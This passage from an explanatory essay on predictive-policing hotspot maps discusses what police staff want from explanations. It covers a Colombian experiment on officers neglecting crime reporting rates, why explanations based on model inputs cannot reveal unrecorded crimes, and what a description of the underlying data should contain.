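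For a hotspot map, however, agreement between officers and software can be misleading. Both may rely on the same reports, as in Nottingham, and their agreement will then make the map look reliable even where both are wrong. Selten and colleagues warn that officers won't correct an AI system's errors when they make the same errors themselves, and may reject a fairer system that contradicts their judgment.

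### What police staff want from an explanation

Explanations can also fail because they don't suit the people who use them. In *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement*, Herrewijnen, Loerakker and colleagues (2024) studied Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, software that sorts documents into categories. These employees cared a great deal about whether an explanation was usable and useful, and less about whether it made the model interpretable or understandable. The researchers note that people often misunderstand explanations that are too technical or abstract.

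The finding may not carry over to maps. Someone sorting documents can usually check a label by reading the document, but an officer can't check a forecast by looking at the cell. Understanding the basis of a forecast should therefore matter more for a map. The Milwaukee officers seemed to want an explanation along with the numbers, since one said that raw numbers need "some interpretation."

There is little other evidence on the subject. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) notes that researchers know little about what police staff think of AI in their everyday work. It cites one study that found mixed views among officers, and says Herrewijnen and colleagues found positive attitudes.

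### When the reporting rate is on the screen

A better explanation might tell officers what share of crimes victims report in each area. *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Colombia that tested whether police would use this information. The researchers were looking for selection neglect, the mistake of making predictions from data without considering how the data were produced. Someone makes this mistake by assuming that a neighbourhood with twice as many reports must have twice as much crime.

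The team, which included a member of Colombia's national police, set out its plan in a public trial register under the title *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (2025). Superior officers summoned 400 senior officers, and the researchers expected 200 to 400 of them to take part in September 2025. In the main task, each officer saw two imaginary neighbourhoods and earned money for sending a patrol to the one with more total crime, including unreported crime. The screen showed the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate for each neighbourhood. In some rounds it also showed facts unrelated to crime, such as the residents' average age.

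Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate gives the number of crimes. A neighbourhood with 12 reports and a 30% reporting rate had 40 crimes, while one with 18 reports and a 60% rate had 30. The patrol should therefore go to the first neighbourhood, even though it has fewer reports.

The researchers then varied the conditions at random:

- **Unequal reporting:** for some officers, one city's reporting rates ranged from 40% to 90% and the other's from 10% to 60%, although crime was the same on average. Anyone who ignored the rates would see nearly twice as many reports in the first city and might think it nearly twice as dangerous.
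- **Feedback:** for some, patrolling a city raised the reporting rate of its next neighbourhood by 15%, while the rate in the other city fell by the same amount.
- **Advice:** some saw recommendations from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates, some from an otherwise identical one that did not, and some saw none.

González and colleagues report discouraging results in a later version of the paper. Many of the officers who considered reporting rates adjusted for them only when the arithmetic was easy. When rates differed between groups, officers overestimated crime in the group with more complete records, and feedback made this worse. The algorithm that corrected for reporting did not improve predictions, because the officers who neglected reporting rates overrode it.

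These conditions were much easier than real police work, where reporting rates are uncertain and maps normally don't show them. The officers were given exact rates and paid for correct answers. However, the researchers expected some of the summoned officers to rush to collect the completion payment, so haste may explain part of the neglect.

The correcting algorithm could also be wrong. It averaged each neighbourhood's corrected figure with the mean for the last three neighbourhoods from the same city, which gave officers no extra information about the current choice. If a neighbourhood had 40 crimes and the last three from its city averaged 20, it would score 30. If the other had 30 crimes and the last three from its city averaged 50, it would score 40, and the algorithm would wrongly recommend it. An officer who did the division correctly would have been right to override the algorithm.

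### Why a list of inputs can't show a missing crime

The Colombian officers at least had the reporting rate, which an ordinary explanation tool could not have supplied because it works only with the model and its inputs. If police recorded three burglaries in a cell, the tool would give the same explanation whether three happened or six. Even a better tool could not distinguish these cases without information from outside the records.

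In the example of the self-exciting model, cell A scored 0.144 with complete records. An explanation could correctly attribute 35% of that score to the background rate, 31% to yesterday's crime, 21% to the crime five days ago and 13% to the crime ten days ago. If yesterday's victim had not called the police, the score would have been 0.099, and the explanation would attribute 51% to the background rate, 31% to the crime five days ago and 19% to the crime ten days ago. The shares add up to 100% in both cases, apart from rounding, and a user could not tell from the second explanation that a crime was missing.

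A confidence percentage doesn't help either, because it can only reflect how well the model predicts future records. The software could give a high confidence percentage to a prediction that police will record few burglaries in an area where many happen.

Under-recording of crime also mostly keeps places off the map, but users usually ask why the software marked a place. Although one of the SKALA analysts wanted to know why an area was unmarked, a list of inputs could only have shown that it had few recorded burglaries.

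### What a description of the data should contain

Users could judge a map better if it came with a description of how the records came about. The description would need at least the following information, much of which people in Milwaukee asked about.

| Item | What to include | What it helps a user notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whether the records are calls, crime reports, arrests or stops, and whether the software uses the first code or the corrected one | A "robbery" that turned out not to be one, or a call about someone who had done nothing |
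| Crime types | Which offences the map covers, and how much each one counts | Common thefts hiding rare stabbings |
| Share discovered by patrols | The percentage for each type of crime and, if possible, each area | Hotspots that mostly show where officers have been |
| Reporting rates | An estimate for each type of crime and area, with its source, year and margin of error | Quiet areas where victims don't call |
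| Date range | The first and last day of the records, delays in entering them, and any changes in police practice | Old patterns, or a rise caused by a new enforcement campaign |

Departments already hold most of this information, but some, such as Plainfield's, could only have entered "unknown" for the share discovered by patrols. Even that would be useful, because a user who saw "unknown" beside drug possession would have good reason to doubt the hotspots. A missing figure would matter much less for burglary.

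Reporting rates would have to come from a local victim survey, given how much they differ between districts in Bogotá. Users could learn from the survey that the map may neglect a district, but not which of its streets to patrol.

The Colombian results suggest that the description should estimate total crime for the reader by dividing recorded crimes by the reporting rate. Suppose one cell has 14 recorded crimes and a reporting rate between 24% and 32%, while another has 13 and a rate between 10% and 16%. Few officers on a busy shift would work out which cell probably had more crime. A note could give estimates of about 44 to 58 crimes for the first cell and 81 to 130 for the second, although chance differences in who reported would make the true ranges wider. An officer could then see that the cell ranked lower on the map probably has more crime.

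There is some evidence that openness about data helps. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people reached appropriate trust in an AI agent more often when it was explicit about possible biases in its data or algorithm than when it described its abilities or how it made decisions. However, officers who ignore a reporting rate, or override an algorithm that corrects for it, may ignore a written description too.

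To test whether explanations help people judge a map, researchers could combine the designs used in Milwaukee and Colombia. They would simulate a city with a known number of crimes, hide some of them from the records, and give officers and analysts the resulting map. Some participants would get a list of the model's inputs and others a description of the data. The researchers could then count how often each group sent patrols to the areas with the most crime, including areas the map left unmarked.
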